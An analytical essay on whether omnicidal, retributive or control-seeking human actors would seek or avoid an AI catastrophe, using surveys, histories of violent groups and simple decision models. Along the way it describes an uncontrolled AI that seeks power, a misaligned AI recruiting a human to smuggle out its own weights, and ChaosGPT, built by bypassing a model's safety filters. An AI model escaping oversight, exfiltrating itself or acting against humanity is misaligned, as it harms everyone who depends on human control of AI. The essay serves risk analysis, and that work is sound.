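# Whether hostile actors with extreme goals would seek or avoid AI catastrophe

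## The actors, the risks and the outcomes in question

Hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Nearly everyone wants to avoid that, and much of the research on the danger assumes that everyone does. "We are all on the same side when it comes to existential risks", Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), meaning risks of extinction or of some other disaster from which humanity could never recover. A person who wants all humans dead is not on that side, and it is doubtful that someone is if he wants his enemies to suffer without end or would rather see humanity end than see a rival win. Little has been written about what such people would do about advanced AI. Surveys, the history of violent groups and recent AI incidents provide some evidence on parts of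 the question, and the rest is argument or guesswork.

Whether a hostile actor would want an AI catastrophe depends on the actor's goals and the kind of catastrophe. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants all humans dead. A retributive actor wants those it calls evil to suffer extremely, and so needs them alive. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control and kills everyone. A man who wanted every human dead, himself included, would get his wish without having done anything. A dictator who wanted the people who betrayed him punished for ever would lose everything he cared about, because he would be dead and his enemies would be beyond his reach.

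### Accident, misuse and control

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that it had become common to divide the risks from AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is serious harm that an AI system causes without its developers or users intending it. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad compared with competitors'.

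The Uber crash counts as an accident because nobody at the company wanted anyone to die, even though somebody was plainly at fault. But one commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner were "accidents" and that people still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage suits this report better because what matters here is whether anybody wanted the harm.

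AI misuse is serious harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The paper's own definition also requires that the user act against the developer's intent. That condition makes sense for a company worried about misuse by its customers, but the broader definition here omits it because it would exclude hostile actors who build or train the system themselves, such as a dictator with a state laboratory.

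Whether the dictator can get what he wants depends on intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what the person directing it wants, whether that is good or bad. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined the term in much this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). In an earlier essay, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants but may still get it wrong. An intent-aligned AI would try to help doctors treat patients if it worked for a hospital, and would try to find the dictator's enemies and keep them alive and in pain if it worked for him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that nobody can use a vastly capable AI to set up a totalitarian dictatorship unless the AI is aligned enough to carry out the plan.

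An uncontrolled AI, by contrast, is an AI powerful enough to take over that pursues goals nobody chose for it. Christiano's stock example is a system whose long-run goal is to have a great many paperclips exist, while humanity's goal is to flourish. Such a system need not hate anyone to be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the danger to ordinary optimisation, in which more resources, continued operation and freedom of action help a system complete its task, whatever the task is. The paper adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power, and the point is still disputed.

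Permanent loss of control could also lead to outcomes other than extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the outcomes would vary in severity and could include a lasting dystopia or a humanity that survives but no longer matters. This complicates matters for the omnicidal actor, because an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone or might leave people alive in conditions he did not want either.

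### When one event is both

A single event can involve both accident and misuse. In 2023, a month after the release of the language model GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT. Hendrycks and colleagues report that its instructions were to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance," and "attain immortality." The agent looked up material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but got no further because it could not carry out long-term plans. The list is not a coherent statement of anyone's aims, since global dominance requires people to dominate.

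An owner might build and launch a far more capable system to destroy one enemy country, and the system might do so and then kill the owner's own people in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. The attack on the enemy would be misuse, but the deaths at home would be an accident because the owner did not intend them. If the owner were an omnicidal actor, he would have intended those deaths too, and the whole event would count as misuse.

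Such cases do not fit neatly into classifications of AI risk. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control under malfunctions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) acknowledges that deliberate design choices, as well as unintended behaviour, may lead an AI to work against human oversight, but concentrates on losses of control that no human intends. These choices are reasonable for people who study engineering failures, but they tend to leave a person who wants control to be lost without a clear place under either malicious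 use or malfunctions.

### Extinction and suffering catastrophe

The dictator's ambition, carried far enough, leads to a suffering catastrophe, an outcome with suffering so vast or lasting that many would judge it worse than human extinction. Researchers often call the risk of such an outcome an s-risk. An example would be a regime that used AI to make itself permanent and then tortured a large part of its population generation after generation.

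The idea that anything could be worse than extinction starts from individuals. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that people commonly regard long torture followed by death as worse than death alone, and they carry the comparison over to whole civilisations, with a "global hellscape" in the place of torture. They define a suffering risk by quantity, as severe suffering that vastly exceeds everything on Earth so far. But a quantity that large need not be worse than extinction if the population is huge and most of it is happy, so they separate several outcomes:

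- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the fraction is big enough to outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones even when one counts everybody who will ever live.

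The comparison with extinction scores a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. If most lives are unhappy, the total falls below zero, which is the score of an empty world. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and suffering across all lives, might still accept a bad period if enough happy lives came later, but the pan-generational case rules that out. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering would need much less of it to judge an outcome worse than extinction.

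Extinction would end all human suffering, so a hostile actor who seeks one of the two catastrophes has reason to avoid the other. It would end the punishment that the dictator wants to inflict. A person who wants humanity gone because life contains so much pain would regard the dictator's world as about the worst possible outcome.

An uncontrolled AI seems much more likely to cause extinction than a hellscape. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, most of the goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures would not produce a system that sets out to cause it. The guide's exception is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in making an AI care about suffering, but an error makes it try to increase suffering instead of reducing it. Something similar happened on a harmless scale at OpenAI, where a bug made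 a language model maximise the outputs that people rated worst instead of minimising them. The guide also describes suffering as a side effect, for instance if a future civilisation forced vast numbers of sentient digital minds to do its computing. These claims are based on reasoning about how goals and training work, and nobody has measured how often powerful AI systems would lead to either outcome, because no such systems exist yet.

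### Two meanings of "worse than death"

When people say that a hostile actor cares about outcomes worse than death, they may mean that he wants to *inflict* such an outcome on others, as the dictator does. They may also mean that he *believes* some outcome, typically a rival's victory, is worse than human extinction, and so would accept extinction to prevent it.

Some people hold this belief about their own lives. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of hospital patients with severe illness, in which a majority judged incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube to be worse than death. The patients were ranking possible futures only for themselves, whereas a leader who thinks his nation would be better dead than conquered makes the same sort of ranking on behalf of other people, and possibly of everyone.

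The wish to inflict suffering and the fear of a rival's victory lead to different behaviour. An actor who wants to inflict suffering needs living victims and a means of holding them, so the risk that an AI kills everyone is a reason for him not to launch it. An actor who dreads a rival's victory more than extinction will launch a poorly controlled AI rather than accept certain defeat. If the rival weakens or makes peace, he has no more reason than anyone else to risk extinction, whereas the wish to torture one's enemies can outlast a peace treaty. The same actor can have both motives. A dictator who does might be careful with AI while he is winning and become reckless when he is close to defeat.

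Hendrycks and colleagues describe a military leader who estimates that deploying more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AIs, while holding back would bring a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They think a rational leader might accept the 10 percent risk. This is worrying because a leader could accept it without thinking defeat worse than extinction. If losing control means extinction and the weapons otherwise guarantee that he avoids defeat, deploying them has the lower expected harm as long as extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). The belief that defeat is worse than extinction is stronger and presumably rarer, and a leader who held it would deploy the weapons at much worse odds.

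No one knows how often real conflicts push leaders this way with AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that conflicts outside the great powers make it more likely that someone will deploy an AI that humans cannot adequately control. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three main hypotheses because there is little direct evidence.

### Where the intent to kill may lie

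Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. They illustrate each category with a story, which they present as a possibility they hope to prevent rather than a forecast.

| Where the intent to kill lies | What happens in the story | Does any human want everyone dead? |
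|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Machines take over work and politics, farming stops paying, and people starve | No |
| In states | Automated border defences answer each other's attacks until a world war follows | No |
| In institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff | No |
| In a few individuals | Groups that want humanity gone plan an attack with the help of AI | Yes |
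| In the AI itself | AI systems that run the economy use the last humans as raw material | No |

The last column, which is not part of their taxonomy, shows how rarely the omnicidal actor appears in it. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody meant to kill *some* people and nearly everybody died as a result. They borrow this from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for killing bystanders. The company with the vaccine wanted a bargaining chip and its own employees to live. It belongs with the leader who gambles to avoid defeat, and a policy aimed only at people who hate humanity would miss it.

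Each scenario is assigned to the first category that fits, so that the categories don't overlap, and individuals come before the AI in the order. If a man launches an AI in order to kill everyone, and the AI then does so for reasons of its own, the deaths are attributed to the man. That seems right as a matter of blame, but it hides whether he needed the AI to obey him or only needed to release it. The individuals in the story have several motives that do not all require the same kind of AI, including revenge for past evils, a fresh start with AI in humanity's place, an end to suffering, and the feeling of power that would come from killing everyone.

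The dictator has no place in the table. Critch and Tsimerman deal only with killing, and he wants his victims alive.

### What such actors might do

An actor with one of these goals could *build* a dangerous AI, or launch one that someone else has built, knowing that he might lose control of it. He could *avoid* the technology because it threatens what he wants. If he thinks other people's AI will ruin his plans, he could try to *suppress* it through politics or sabotage. Or he could wait for a developer's accident and *exploit* it, for example by obstructing the people trying to contain it. The same actor may do different things at different times, and a group with little money or skill may be able to do only some of them.

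A threat can deter only someone who has something to lose. The danger of the AI itself may deter a dictator, who has to survive to rule and punish, but it gives someone who wants everyone dead no reason to hold back. That person might still give up on an attempt they expected to fail.

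## Which extreme goals call for catastrophe, and how common they are

How much an actor would lose in a catastrophe depends mostly on who must survive it for his goal to be achieved. Most extreme goals, including some very cruel ones, require some people to survive, so anyone who holds such a goal should regard human extinction as a failure. A few people have goals that require no survivors.

| What the actor wants | Who must survive | What extinction does to the goal |
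|---|---|---|
| Every human dead (omnicidal) | Nobody | Fulfils it |
| Humans gone so that nature can recover (also omnicidal) | Animals, plants and a habitable Earth | Fulfils it only if the rest of nature survives |
| A fresh start for a chosen few | The chosen few and a habitable Earth | Defeats it |
| Extreme suffering for others (retributive or sadistic) | The victims, and someone or something to torment them | Defeats it |
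| Rule over others (control-seeking) | The ruler and obedient subjects | Defeats it |
| A world without modern technology (anti-technology) | People who live without it | Defeats it |

Retributive actors and sadists share a row in the table, but a retributive actor cares who suffers, while anybody's suffering will do for a sadist. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the kind of person who might misuse advanced AI, notes that many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, whereas sadists and other malevolent people are generally self-centred. A sadist therefore has to survive the catastrophe to enjoy the result, but a fanatic might not mind dying if he trusted somebody, or some machine, to go on punishing his enemies.

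A person who wants humanity gone for nature's sake would get what he wants from a disaster that killed only humans, but an uncontrolled AI that stripped the planet for raw materials would destroy the forests too.

### The button test

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, criticized existential risk researchers for grouping terrorists, rogue states and psychopaths together, although the end of the world would not serve most terrorists' goals. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The Islamic State wanted Muslim control of the Middle East, which requires both Muslims and the region to survive. North Korea's leaders may want to rule the world, but an all-out nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter, ruin harvests worldwide and weaken their control over whatever territory they had.

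Torres later turned the point into a thought experiment about a button that would instantly kill every human being. In this test, someone is an omnicidal actor if and only if they would press the button, regardless of how capable they are or how many people they have killed. Most terrorists would not press it, because they want to free a territory, bring down a government or impose a religion, and they need living people for that.

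The test is useful because it separates what a person wants from what he is able to do. But unlike any real weapon, the button is free, instant and certain to work. Someone who would press it on the worst night of his life may no longer want to a few days later, long before he could have built anything. So probably far more people would press the button than would spend years trying to build a real weapon.

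A person may also refuse to believe that the button in the thought experiment would kill everyone. Suppose a man is sure that God will lift the faithful to safety. He might press the button expecting his friends to live, and everyone would die. He is not omnicidal, because he wants survivors. Extinction would defeat his goal, but that wouldn't stop him from causing it if he didn't expect it.

### Beliefs that could bring a group to want it

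Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, looked for ideologies that could lead a whole group to seek human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whereas Torres's button covers only extinction. They identified three plausible candidates: cathartic utopianism, extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism.

Cathartic utopians believe that the present world is so corrupt that it has to be destroyed before a better one can begin. This belief appears at the extremes of several major religions, in new religious movements and among groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples are Heaven's Gate; the American group The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader expected to emerge from the apocalypse as a new Christ. Most people with such beliefs are harmless to others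 because they are content to prepare for destruction they expect God or somebody else to carry out, but a minority are dangerous because they think they have to start it themselves.

Many cathartic utopians expect a select few to survive and rebuild, so they would not press Torres's button if they understood it. Others accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain, and they might press it.

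Extreme environmentalists divide in a similar way. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto called humanity an "alien species" to be expunged from the planet, a clear statement of omnicidal intent. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola also talked about a button, and said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if it meant that "millions of people would die". But even ten million people are little more than a thousandth of humanity, so Linkola's button, unlike Torres's, would leave most people alive. Ted Kaczynski, the anti-technology American known as the Unabomber, was further still from seeking extinction. Torres points out that he wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out, as do Kallenborn and Ackerman.

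RISE, a radical environmental group, is hard to classify. It wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. By the button test, RISE was not omnicidal, because the button would have killed the revolutionaries too. But its plan would still have killed everyone else. Under the rule of transferred intent that Critch and Tsimerman use, RISE would have been guilty of intentional omnicide if the plan had killed the revolutionaries as well.

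The distinction still matters for predicting what such a group would do. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that a plan to repopulate the Earth rules out any method that would leave the Earth unable to support life or that the group could not exempt itself from. A group like RISE would therefore have good reason to avoid an uncontrolled AI that might kill everyone, unless it thought it could survive one. But a plan to leave only a few dozen people alive has almost no room for error, so such a group could cause human extinction even though it wanted some people to survive.

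### The benevolent world-exploder

Strong negative utilitarianism differs from Kallenborn and Ackerman's other candidates because it comes from moral philosophy and its motive is kind. Negative utilitarians, unlike classical ones, give priority to reducing suffering, and those who hold the strong version think nothing else matters.

Strong negative utilitarianism holds that the only moral aim is to have as little suffering as possible. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to imply that anyone able to kill everyone ought to do so, since neither the dead nor people who are never born suffer. Smart called such a person a "benevolent world-exploder". Torres presents this implication as a problem with the theory, and many philosophers have taken it as a reason to reject the theory.

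The argument works only if nothing except suffering matters. Most people who devote themselves to reducing suffering don't believe that. A doctor who treats chronic pain can think that relief is more urgent than pleasure and still believe that happy lives are worth having, or that people have a right not to be killed. The last two beliefs are ordinary, and either one is enough to block Smart's conclusion.

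Someone who accepts the premise still has practical reasons not to act on it. An attempt that killed half of humanity would leave the other half in misery, so Torres expects a negative utilitarian to be interested only in means that would very probably kill everyone. Killing all humans would also leave wild animals suffering, and a single attempt would discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering by decent means. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes in a footnote that prominent negative utilitarians such as Brian Tomasik stress cooperation and compromise with people who hold other values. The footnote also estimates that there are almost certainly fewer than 1,000 radical negative utilitarians in the world. That figure isn't based on a survey, but it seems believable for a position that few people outside philosophy have heard of.

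Smart's objection also applies to the simplest form of classical utilitarianism, which would require killing everybody if happier beings could take their place. Hardly anyone concludes from this that classical utilitarians are dangerous.

As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. In 2025, an adherent of efilism, a related ideology that regards life as a harm, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He used a conventional bomb, but the case shows that ideas of this kind can move an individual to violence.

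### What history's largest killers wanted

The people who have killed on the largest scale had other goals. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes most of the worst atrocities in recent history to fanatics, and defines fanaticism as a combination of three traits: absolute certainty about both facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits to a high degree. A Nazi who stayed open to evidence might change his mind, and a man with hateful beliefs who will not use violence does much less harm.

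The essay lists 116 events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. These events caused 266 million deaths, and the ten deadliest accounted for 181 million of them, or 68 percent. The researchers judged fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of those ten. Of the other two, they attributed King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

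These figures involve a lot of judgement. The list leaves out famines and epidemics that nobody intended, and it counts the Second World War as three events when it could have been one. The researchers say they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. The broad finding is still hard to avoid, because most of the deaths came from the Second World War, Stalin's purges, Mao's campaigns and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah led a holy war against "demons".

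The button test identifies only people who want humanity to end, so it would have missed all of these movements, as well as the rulers who wanted enemies to punish. The Nazis wanted a Reich that would last a thousand years, the communists wanted a classless society, and the Taiping rebels wanted a world cleansed of demons with themselves still in it. The movements and the rulers all planned to be around afterwards.

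The essay also roughly estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people alive today are fanatics, or 6 to 12 percent of the world's population. The researchers added up survey answers, such as support for the death penalty for leaving Islam or for violence against civilians in defence of Christianity. They call the estimate highly uncertain and say it depends heavily on where one sets the threshold for fanaticism. It better reflects how many people endorse some form of violence for a cause than how many would commit it.

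### How many people would create hell

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people hold it to some degree, but they usually want to punish only a small number of serious offenders, and not for ever. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how many people go further. They kept 1,084 of them. The rest failed an attention check, gave no valid age, did not claim to have answered honestly or contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80 percent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 percent deserved unbearable pain for ever.

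Agreement with one lurid statement was not enough to count as a supporter of hell. A respondent had to give all of these answers:

- He agreed, with at least a 5 on a seven-point scale, that if there is no hell, people ought to build one where everyone evil suffers terribly and without end.
- Asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, he picked "Forever" from a list that started at "Not at all".
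- Asked what share of all people deserve unbearable pain for ever, he said 1 percent or more, which is at least 80 million people.

The researchers repeated the count with two other statements in place of the one about hell. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives these results:

| Statement the respondent agreed with | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
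| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

If these numbers are even roughly right, wanting a small suffering catastrophe is far more common than wanting extinction. But there are several reasons to doubt them.

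One limitation is how the researchers recruited the sample. They used Prolific in the US and the UK and Positly in the other countries, both services that pay people to fill in questionnaires online. The US respondents from Prolific were unusually secular, with 39 percent calling themselves atheist or agnostic. In a US sample from Positly, the figure was about 14 percent, which is much closer to what representative surveys find. Some of the gap between countries may therefore come from the difference in recruitment services.

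The groups were also small. The 1,084 people average about 180 per country, and at that size a figure of 12 percent has a margin of error of about five points. Pakistan's group was probably much smaller, because only 13 percent of the people surveyed there met the criteria for inclusion. If the survey had started with about 514 people in each country, about 67 Pakistanis would have qualified, and only about seven of them would have wanted to create hell, which is too few to support a theory.

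Some respondents may not have meant what they said. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with the statement about creating hell, 25 percent agreed with it and also chose "Forever" for the length of the punishment, and 10.5 percent did both and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. So about half of those who agreed that evil people should suffer forever did not choose "Forever" when asked how long. Over half of respondents in the other countries sampled through Positly also agreed with the statement, compared with 18 to 20 percent in the US and the UK. The researchers suspect that many people in a hurry read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Counting only people who gave all three answers removes much of this noise, but probably not all of it. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar though somewhat less retributive results.

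Even a sincere answer may be a poor guide to what a person would do, and the survey did not measure behaviour. Agreement with creating hell correlated with sadism, measured by a separate questionnaire, at 0.25, and with several statements typical of fanatics at 0.26 to 0.37. This is weak evidence that the answers are not random clicking, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between people and only links some answers to others. A devout Christian or Muslim can also believe that hell is just and still be appalled at the idea of people building it, because both religions reserve that judgement to God. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has ever proposed doing so.

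They have an interesting reply to the objection that people say they want things they would never act on. Acting usually takes far more effort than talking, but sufficiently powerful AI might change that. If a machine asks its owner what he wants and then brings it about, deciding the fate of his enemies takes no more effort than filling in a questionnaire. This seems right, but it applies only to someone who commands such a machine, and that person would have more time to think than a survey respondent who is paid by the questionnaire. The survey is best taken as evidence that a wish for eternal punishment is not confined to a few cranks, but it doesn't show how many people would act on that wish.

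### The need for chaos

Psychologists and political scientists have come closer to asking people about the end of the world by measuring a "need for chaos". Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define this as a wish to tear down the existing order and its institutions so that something new can start. They measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". They argue that it develops when people who care a great deal about dominating others feel that society has marginalized them, and above all when they feel they have personally lost status, so they do not regard it as a fixed trait.

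The evidence comes from eight surveys of Americans with 10,921 participants in total. In the survey used to develop the need for chaos scale, 1,004 adults scored an average of 0.17 on a range from 0 to 1, so most people have little appetite for chaos. For each standard deviation increase in need for chaos, people said they intended to share hostile rumours about politicians more often, by about 10 percentage points on average, though this ranged from 4 to 19 points between surveys. Chaos-seekers were willing to spread rumours about both parties, including their own.

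Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, put the statements to 12,250 people in four countries. One statement describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start all over. A statistical method that groups people with similar answers sorted the respondents into four profiles.

| Profile | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Average agreement with the fantasy (1 to 7) |
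|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.30 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.48 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.70 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.09 |

Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reported that about 15 percent of the US population desires chaos. That matches the combined share of American Rebuilders and High Chaos respondents, but the two groups differ importantly. Rebuilders tend to agree that political institutions are beyond repair and should come down, but they lean against the fantasy about the disaster and against destruction for its own sake, which only the High Chaos respondents embrace.

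Even those who agree with the statement are not clearly omnicidal, because it has a small group survive and start again. That matches RISE's goal rather than the Gaia Liberation Front's goal of human extinction. If Petersen and colleagues are right that chaos-seekers hope to gain status in the disorder that follows, they also need other people to survive.

The High Chaos figures may also be too high. All seven statements were worded so that agreement meant wanting chaos, and some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. In the US data from Arceneaux and colleagues, High Chaos respondents leaned further towards agreement than Low Chaos respondents on each of six political statements, including that the country should halt all further immigration and that the death penalty is never justified. Some people do hold both views, and most of these differences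 were small enough to be chance, but habitual agreers in the High Chaos group would produce this pattern. However, when Petersen and colleagues tried a version of the scale with two statements worded the other way round, the overall spread of scores barely changed.

Arceneaux and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to take part in an illegal protest in the next few years, on a scale from 0 to 10. After adjustment for age, education, personality and other factors, American High Chaos respondents scored 2.8 points higher than Low Chaos respondents, and British ones 0.9 points higher. This is again what people say they would do, and an illegal protest is far less extreme than mass murder. Five percent of American adults is more than ten million people. If any noticeable share of them acted on the fantasy, there would have been many more attempts to destroy humanity.

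### Eight billion people

Kallenborn and Ackerman write that with roughly eight billion people alive, at least a handful will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity. This argument is hard to dispute and doesn't need surveys to support it, because given enough people, somebody will want almost anything. Someone may want to take the whole world with him when he kills himself, believe that a voice has ordered him to end it, or reach the decision through private beliefs that make sense to nobody else.

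The risk from such people depends on how many people have the means to kill everyone. Suppose, arbitrarily, that one person in 100 million would press Torres's button and would work to obtain one. That makes 80 people in the world. If *n* people at random have access to something that could kill everyone, the chance that at least one of the 80 is among them is 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)ⁿ. That chance is about one in 100,000 for 1,000 people, 1 percent for a million, and 63 percent for 100 million. Torres makes the same kind of calculation for accidents, finding that if 500 people had a doomsday button and each had a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, disaster within the decade would be about 99 percent likely.

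Access to the means of destroying the world is not random. Someone determined to destroy it may look for a job that brings him closer to the means, and employers may screen him out. Still, the danger from a few dozen omnicidal people is minor while very few people have the means, but becomes serious if the means spread widely.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also find reassurance in how hard it would be to form an omnicidal group. At present a lone individual would find it much harder to cause harm on this scale than several people working together, and in most cases all the members of a group would have to share the goal. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, such as family obligation, romance or thrills, but those reasons will rarely make someone accept the death of everybody they have ever met. A group would need an ideology that justifies this, and few do. The 80 omnicidal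 people in the hypothetical figure above would also have to find one another without attracting police attention, and have the right skills.

This is a good reply to the argument from eight billion, but it holds only while the work requires colleagues. An AI that could do the technical work would not have to share its user's beliefs, as a human recruit would. Whether it helped would depend on how its developers trained it and what safeguards they put around it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* likewise argues that a person or small group has until now needed control of a state to do harm on a vast scale, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that limit.

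Few actors with extreme goals currently have the means to cause a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that the ambitions of violent groups have always far exceeded their abilities, and they rate the risk that terrorists will cause existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term. States are more capable, but the three governments that the essay describes as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, rule about 2 percent of the world's population and produce about 0.5 percent of its income. Human extinction would also leave these governments with no subjects to rule and no enemies to defeat.

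## When an actor would accept the risk of an AI catastrophe

A dictator may risk human extinction even though it would defeat everything he wants. Suppose rebels are closing in on his palace and a half-tested AI is his last hope of staying in power. If he does nothing, he expects to lose his rule and probably his life. He therefore has far less to lose from a launch that might kill everyone than he did a year earlier, though he is just as averse to extinction.

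### A simple decision model

An actor who is able to launch a dangerous AI has to compare launching it with holding back. Four numbers are enough for a rough comparison:

- *c* is the value to him of a world run by an AI he controls.
- *x* is the value to him of extinction by an uncontrolled AI.
- *b* is the value he expects if he does not build.
- *q* is his chance of keeping control, from 0 to 1.

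If he launches, he gets *c* with probability *q* and *x* with probability 1 − *q*. So he builds when

*qc* + (1 − *q*)*x* > *b*.

If he prefers control to extinction, so that *c* is greater than *x*, this is the same as

*q* > (*b* − *x*) / (*c* − *x*).

The fraction on the right is his build threshold, the lowest chance of keeping control at which he prefers launching to holding back.

The values in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much worse a dictator finds death than exile. The zero point is arbitrary, and doubling every value or adding 50 to each does not change the threshold. The values describe only what the actor wants, even if that is horrible for everyone else.

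| Actor | *c* | *x* | *b* | Builds when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure dictator | 100 | −100 | 50 | *q* is above 0.75 |
| Dictator facing ruin | 100 | −100 | −100 | *q* is above 0 |
| Retributive actor | 100 | 0 | 10 | *q* is above 0.10 |
| Retributive actor who expects a hated rival order | 100 | 0 | −50 | Always |
| Omnicidal actor | 100 | 100 | 0 | Always |
| Anti-technology actor | −80 | −100 | 0 | Never |

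The secure dictator already has most of what he wants, so he would build the AI only if his chance of keeping control were better than 75 percent. He would still accept almost a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, including himself. Ordinary governments might not be much more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A dictator facing ruin as bad for him as extinction would build at any positive *q*.

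The retributive actor scores extinction at 0 because nobody is being punished, but nobody he hates is thriving either. He would launch with an 11 percent chance of control because he gives up little by gambling. If he expects his enemies to rule the world and enjoy it, he prefers extinction and builds even if he is certain to lose control. These results depend heavily on *x*, his score for extinction. If he also fears dying and scores extinction at −100, as the dictator does, his threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.55. It falls only to 0.25 if he expects his enemies to rule.

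The threshold formula does not apply to the omnicidal actor, because it would divide by *c* − *x*, which is zero for him. The original inequality still works. He gets 100 if everyone dies, whether he orders a controlled AI to kill them or an uncontrolled AI does so on its own, and 0 if he holds back. How controllable the AI is therefore makes no difference to him.

The anti-technology actor would hate a world run by AI even if he controlled it. The formula gives him a threshold of 5, which is impossible to meet because a probability can't exceed 1. Even perfect control would be worth −80 to him, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

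### Suppressing AI instead of building it

An actor who dreads the future he expects can also try to prevent it by stopping other people's AI. If *s* is his chance of success, *n* the value to him of a world without advanced AI and *k* the cost of trying, suppression is worth

*sn* + (1 − *s*)*b* − *k*.

The term *k* covers everything the actor loses by making the attempt, including money, arrests and retaliation. For the retributive actor who expects the hated rival order, *b* = −50. If *n* = 10, *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, suppression is worth 2 − 40 − 5 = −43 to him, which is better than the −50 he gets by waiting. With the other values unchanged, he would make the attempt at any chance of success above about 8 percent.

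If he could build an AI himself with only a 5 percent chance of controlling it, his expected payoff would be 0.05 × 100 = 5, far better than −43. So he may sabotage laboratories until he has the means to open his own. An observer could infer little from his attacks on AI about what he would do with an AI of his own.

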